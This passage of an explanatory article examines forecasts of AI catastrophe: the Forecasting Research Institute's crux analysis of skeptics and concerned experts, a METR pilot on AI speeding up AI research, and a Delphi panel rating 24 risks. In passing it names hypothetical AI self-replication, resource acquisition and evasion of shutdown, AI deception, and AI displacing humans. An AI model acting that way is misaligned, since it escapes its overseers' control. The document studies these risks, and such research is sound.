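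Let *p* be her present estimate, *c* the chance of the event, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ her estimates if it does or doesn't happen. The value of the crux to her is

*c* × *D*(*r*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*r*₀, *p*),

where *D*(*r*, *p*) = *r* log(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)).

*D* measures how far an estimate has moved, and is zero if it hasn't. Because it uses logarithms, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for far more than one from 15% to 15.1%. With base-10 logarithms, Alice's crux scores 0.0045. The best possible question, one whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe happens, would score 0.217 for her. Her crux therefore scores about 2% of the maximum, which was high for the concerned group.

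Skeptics can't expect to change their minds much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also see more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise her estimate to 1%, because that possibility alone would put her present estimate above 0.1%. Scoring each crux as a share of the person's own maximum allows for this. On that measure, the median skeptic's best crux scored 9.5%, and the median concerned participant's best scored 5.3%. Both figures are probably too high, because when people make dozens of rough forecasts and the organisers pick each person's highest score, some of those scores will be high by accident.

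### What the cruxes showed

The table gives median answers for six of the events. Before the discussions, the medians for the risk of catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
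| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

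Of the events that could happen by 2030, each group would learn the most about the risk from a change of mind by people it already trusted. The concerned group would be much less worried if researchers such as Christiano, Nanda and Soares became much less worried. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about these researchers said it would make no difference to them. The median member of either group would not change their estimate of the risk based on American economic growth, a popular topic in debates about AI.

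Some of these answers are unstable. When concerned participants had ten minutes to consider two events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people, their median risk estimate afterwards was 37%. When they spent an hour on a version of the question, it was 17%, lower than their opening estimate. The wording or the participants may have differed slightly, but the participants may also have realised, on reflection, that such disasters could frighten governments into acting.

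The institute also calculated how much each crux should narrow the gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant, for all 121 possible pairs. The crux in the first row of the table should narrow it the most. The median pair for that crux was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both aliases).

| | Chance that evaluators find these abilities | Risk now | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't |
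|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

The institute combines their probabilities for the event by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, roughly one point below the current 22.7. The published figure, 21.48, seems to come from measuring disagreement with logarithms, which gives a reduction of 5.35%, and applying that percentage to the 22.7 points. Either way, learning the answer to one of the best questions found should reduce the disagreement by about a twentieth.

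The expected gap shrinks slightly only because Blake thinks the abilities are less likely to appear than Yael does, which gives more weight to the outcome that would reassure Yael. By Yael's own odds, the two possible estimates average 22.9%, the same as Yael's current estimate. If evaluators did find the abilities, Blake's estimate would hardly change and the gap would grow to 30 points. The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to whether AI has these abilities but doesn't settle it, because evaluators must conclude that AI has all three.

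A much better crux is possible in principle. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely the growth is, so finding out whether it happens would remove nearly all of their disagreement. The two groups found no crux this good because they disagreed about what events would mean as well as how likely they were. Several events together might still explain much more than 5% of the disagreement, but the organisers didn't ask about combinations.

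### Disagreement about the long run

The two sides gave surprisingly similar forecasts for some distant events. The median skeptic thought there was a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant put the chance at 88%. They also answered a question about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, a halving of the population because of AI, or a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

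| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These are separate medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. They suggest that much of the dispute is about speed. The concerned group expects the danger this century, while the skeptics spread the risk over the next thousand years. The median answer for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

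Skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long wait after AI surpasses people at most mental work. A few important tasks may still need humans, as self-driving cars have shown. Robots may improve more slowly than software, and an AI would need physical abilities to gain control of resources. Societies may also choose not to use the AI they have built. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

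The wider definition also explains part of the agreement. With the deadline still at 2100, the concerned group's estimate is about five times the skeptics' for the wider set of outcomes, but well over a hundred times theirs for existential catastrophe. The gap in percentage points, however, is larger for the wider set. Some skeptics also thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one described a 1% risk as high.

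The wording leaves some doubt about what participants meant. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people followed the advice of machines that served their interests. A participant who thought it would could give an early date for displacement and still expect a good future.

### Disagreement that goes beyond AI

Rosenberg and colleagues found two different starting points behind these forecasts. Skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so a claim that humanity will suddenly end needs very strong evidence. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected something similar when a machine more intelligent than humans appears. They were also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps, while skeptics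 wanted to see AI do something dangerous first.

This explanation fits what participants wrote, but it is the hardest of the four to test. The project covered only one subject, so nobody knows whether the same people would split the same way over nuclear power, for example. The organisers suggest repeating the exercise on another topic.

Limited changes in belief may be normal for this method. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who took part in other such projects, of whom about 34% described some change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often test their rival theories with an experiment, whereas the AI groups must wait until 2030 for even a weak test of theirs.

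### A pilot on faster AI research

In 2025 METR worked with the institute on a smaller study of one step in the argument, Christiano's claim that progress will speed up sharply once AI does AI research. The participants were 10 superforecasters and 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, so they don't represent AI researchers in general.

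The study measured progress by "effective compute", which combines extra computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much power for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants forecast whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean progress three times as fast.

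The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants assumed that AI already did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, narrowing the gap from 12 points to 2.5. This crux did far better than any in the 2023 project, perhaps because it is so closely tied to the event being forecast. The gap narrowed because the superforecasters' median rose, while the experts' hardly changed. With so few participants, one or two different answers could change this pattern.

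The two groups disagreed, however, on questions about society. Participants estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The experts' median estimates were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed that progress became three or even ten times faster, so the gap remained. If both estimates tripled, for example, 18% would become 54% and 0.5% would become 1.5%.

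In their written reasons, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Superforecasters were divided about that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. METR calls the results only suggestive, but they resemble those of the 2023 project, where the sides could agree that very capable AI was coming and still disagree about how it would affect the world.

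### Anonymous rounds with 272 experts

The Delphi method deals with disagreement without debate. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the rest, and reading the reasons helps experts notice when they have misread a definition.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used three such rounds between September and November 2025 to compare 24 risks. This is the MIT study of catastrophic harm whose 10% figure is similar to AI Impacts' median for extinction. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who began the study, 214 finished. To take part, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

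Except when naming their top concerns, the experts rated only risks in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. This meant that a specialist in discrimination did not have to guess about biological weapons, but it may have raised the estimates if people chose their fields because they were worried about the risks.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. Experts answered once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming practical, cost-effective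 safeguards.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe as things are | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had an average estimate of at least 10%. With new safeguards, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined estimate, and these figures can't simply be added up because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both of the top two rows. Eighteen independent risks, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe, would give an 85% chance of at least one, but these risks aren't independent.

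The experts disagreed about which risks were most concerning. Each chose three from the full list, and only 26.8% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power followed with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The experts did share some preferences, since random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%.

### Why agreement can leave the error in place

Delphi studies usually report whether experts reached consensus. Saeri and colleagues counted answers as a consensus if at least 90% fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched it exactly. They applied this rule to questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, but not to the chances of catastrophe, where opinions differed sharply. The panel largely agreed that the public is highly vulnerable and that developers of general-purpose AI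 should do most to prevent harm. The view about responsibility is partly a moral judgment, so no future event could show it to be accurate.

Even when forecasts converge, they may converge on the wrong number. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 2%, and five experts start at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30%. After seeing one another's answers, each moves halfway to the median of 15%. Their answers now run from 10 to 22.5%, half the original range. The closer agreement makes them look more reliable, but the median is still 15%, as far from the true chance as before. Discussion improves such a forecast only if someone contributes a fact or argument that moves the group toward the truth.

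Discussion can also remove an advantage of asking many people. When experts make separate mistakes, some guess too high and others too low, so the average can be better than most individual answers. Once they have all read the same comments, they are more likely to make the same mistake. People who drop out can also create false agreement. If the 58 who left before the end held unusual views, the range of answers would shrink without anyone changing their mind.

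Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts have no tested record as forecasters, and that people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. They suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that a Delphi study can only expose. The 2023 project makes that look optimistic, though the project did locate the disagreement more precisely than a questionnaire could.

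The five years end in September 2030. The panel's estimates without new safeguards imply that, on average, at least two of the 24 risks will have become catastrophic by then. This average doesn't depend on how closely the risks are connected, although one event could count under several. The absence of any catastrophe would be strong evidence against these estimates if the risks are largely independent, but much weaker evidence if they tend to occur together. If governments and companies have introduced safeguards by then, the panel's lower estimates for that case would apply instead.
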